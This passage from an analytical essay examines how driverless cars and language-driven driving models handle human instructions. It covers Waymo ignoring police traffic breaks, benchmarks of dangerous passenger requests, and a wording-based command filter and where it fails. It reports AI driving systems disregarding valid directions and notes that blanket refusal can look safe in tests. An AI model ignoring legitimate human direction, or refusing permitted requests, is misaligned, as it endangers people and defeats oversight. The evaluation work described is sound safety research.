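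The officials' count of 19 passings doesn't show whether an assistant was involved in any of them, so it doesn't measure bad advice. Some or all may have been the software's own mistakes, which would explain why Waymo has its vehicles ask assistants. The NTSB's final report may separate the two causes, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects it to take 12 to 24 months.

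The San Francisco and Austin cases refute the claim that vehicles always ignore dangerous guidance, but they can't show how often the check fails. When an ADS rejects a wrong answer, it stays where it is and nobody outside the company hears about it, so only the failures become public. Two known failures could come from a check that catches nearly every mistake or one that catches very few. The companies could settle this by publishing how many wrong answers their assistants gave and how many the vehicles rejected.

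### Valid directions that vehicles did not follow

An ADS can also fail by not following a legitimate instruction. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, using patrol cars to hold back every lane behind them so that debris could be cleared. Potter writes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo approached the stopped cars, edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap with their vehicles, and the Waymo stayed in line. Hogan describes a more determined attempt in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writing that the Waymo "tried to blow right by".

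Stopping on a motorway is usually dangerous, but during the traffic break it was safer than driving on. The police were also stopping the traffic behind, and a vehicle that continued would have been heading towards people who believed the road was empty. An ADS designed to avoid every stop in a live lane would make the wrong choice here, though nobody has established that this is why the Waymo looked for a gap.

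The officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the event. California's electronic messages to fleet companies would be too slow here, because they allow two minutes for a response. When a patrol car has just pulled out in front of moving traffic, an automated vehicle has to respond within seconds, so it must recognise the signal by itself.

The day before the traffic break, three Waymos had driven into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen such cases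 to federal regulators in June. After the order, it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and claims its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is an average, so it doesn't address the department's concern about one recurring kind of mistake.

On 20 November Waymo recalled its vehicles again. Hogan reports that the recall covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Only the second necessarily involves human directions, since cones and signs alone can close a lane. Hogan asks what a vehicle should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if somebody who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. If Waymo just makes its vehicles more likely to follow hand signals, they will obey more officers but also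 more impostors. The company can reduce both missed signals from officers and obedience to impostors only by making the vehicles better at telling officers from impostors.

People who can see the problem sometimes have no way to give the vehicle a command. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo stopped sideways across a street while making a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes bystanders pleading with the car to move, without effect. A police officer scanned a code on the vehicle to reach Waymo's staff, got in about 30 seconds later and needed nearly another minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car away. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance had found another route, and the police reported no serious consequences.

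There are good reasons not to let any passer-by steer a robotaxi, but the ADS could at least call for help as soon as a bystander shouts, since calling wouldn't move the car anywhere dangerous.

### Six dangerous requests in a simulator

Nobody outside the robotaxi companies knows how many dangerous instructions their vehicles receive, but researchers who test vehicles in a simulator know how many they gave. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that drive from camera images and written instructions. In the main test, each system drove the same simulated scene with two different safe instructions, such as to turn left or to go straight on. The test used 64 such pairs, each in three wordings, for a total of 384 drives per system.

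Even the best system carried out only 12% of the requests, and 93.2% of the successful drives had no successful counterpart with a different instruction. A car that turned left when asked typically failed to go straight on when asked, which suggests that it would have turned left anyway.

You and colleagues also tried six requests that conflicted with safety, the law or physical possibility. Two were to park in an occupied bay. The others were to overtake at once when it was unsafe, follow less than a second behind another car, drive at 14 m/s or more despite a speed restriction, and cut in dangerously.

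| System | Did the forbidden thing | Stayed safe | Gave the full correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| OneVL | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The first column shows that four of the six systems never obeyed. Two of these, SimLingo and OneVL, did not respond safely in any case either. They did not do the forbidden thing, but they did nothing sensible instead, so this was not a refusal.

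A system that rarely responds to instructions will also rarely follow dangerous ones. In a separate test on reconstructions of real roads, opposite instructions changed the position of Alpamayo 1.5 by a median of only 15 cm. LMDrive may have done well on safety simply because it makes little progress and so avoids many dangers. On ordinary routes it scored 0.27 out of 1 for progress, compared with 0.77 for SimLingo.

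All three correct responses were refusals. In the other four cases, the right response was a safe substitute for what the passenger had asked, but none of the six systems produced one in 24 attempts. A car needs to be able to find such a substitute when a passenger says "stop now" on the motorway.

Six cases are too few to rank the systems. A system that obeys a third of all dangerous requests would still obey none of the six about 9% of the time. The test by You and colleagues also included no harmless versions of the six requests, so a system that refused everything would have looked excellent.

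### Filtering commands by their wording

Before Qu and colleagues' system considers the traffic, a language model called Jev estimates the probability that a command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The system refuses the command if that probability is 80% or more, and holds it for clarification if it is between 20% and 80%. The researchers tested 138 commands in English and Chinese, of which 105 were safe, 23 unsafe and 10 borderline. Jev blocked all the unsafe commands and none of the safe ones. It refused none of the borderline commands but held about a third of them, including a request to stay "glued to the bumper" of the car ahead.

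The unsafe commands were probably not very hard to recognise. GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model, had the same perfect score, and the small Llama-3-8B caught 20 of the 23. The set is also so small that a filter that misses one unsafe command in twenty would have a 31% chance of catching all 23.

A filter of this kind can't assess risk that depends on circumstances, because it checks only the words of the command. An order to drive the wrong way up a one-way street explicitly calls for breaking traffic law, so Jev would probably refuse it even at the blind bend, where waiting is more dangerous. Jev would probably accept "Stop now" even with another car one second behind, because the command doesn't call for breaking the law.

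The system can correct its first decision on a stop command when it predicts the traffic. When Qu and colleagues made the simulated drivers more aggressive, with shorter gaps between cars, fewer stop commands ended in a full stop, because the system predicted danger from the car close behind. The motorway example calls for this kind of response, in which the same words lead to different driving in different traffic. The system cannot correct its decision on the wrong-way command, because the text of a refused command never reaches the traffic-prediction stage.

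A system with good predictions may still disobey a reasonable command. GPT-4o-mini received the same predictions as Jev but mostly ignored requests to stop. Its cars averaged 20 m/s after such a request, compared with 4 m/s for Jev's. Jev was instructed to avoid any action with a predicted danger if a safe one existed, and it did so in 98.7% of such decisions. It lapsed in about one of every 77, and it makes two decisions a second. Qu and colleagues point out that it would be easy to add a hard block on actions with a predicted danger when a safe one exists.

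### What the experiments leave untested

In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) used recordings of 849 real scenes. They told a planning system to put the passenger's instruction first unless it was unsafe, and in that case to choose the safest alternative. This is close to the rule that the fleet companies say they follow, but the study could not test the rule. The instructions described what the human driver in the recording had done, so few if any can have been dangerous, and the only measure was how closely the planned path matched the real one.

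The instructions prevented some absurd plans, such as paths that left the scene. After Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues removed about 20 extreme cases, the average instruction made the plans slightly worse, and only the best-worded instruction for each scene improved them, by 5.1%. Each clip took about 20 minutes to process, which is far too slow for responding to a passenger on a motorway.

| Test | Wrong-way driving | Motorway stop | What changes between runs |
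|---|---|---|---|
| Language2Drive, main test | No | No | The request and its wording, in a fixed scene |
| Language2Drive, six dangerous requests | No | No | The request and the scene together |
| Jev, 138 commands | None among the published examples | Stop requests, but without any traffic | The command only |
| Jev, driving tests | No | Yes, in simulated merging and replayed freeway traffic | The command and the traffic |
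| Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues | No | No | Whether there is an instruction, and its wording |

None of the reported tests covers the one-way street, and only Jev's driving tests, which used very short runs, cover a stop on a motorway. No test includes the mistake that occurred in Austin, where a trusted human gave the vehicle a false answer about the scene.

Language2Drive's method of pairs would suit such a test if researchers reversed it, keeping the command the same and changing the street. In each pair, the assistant's "clear" would be true in one run and false in the other, with the motorcyclist sometimes in view and sometimes behind a van. A vehicle that always refused would fail when "clear" was true, and one that always obeyed would fail when it was false. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle accepts fewer than one false "clear" in 1,000, researchers would have to see it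 reject about 3,000 in a row.
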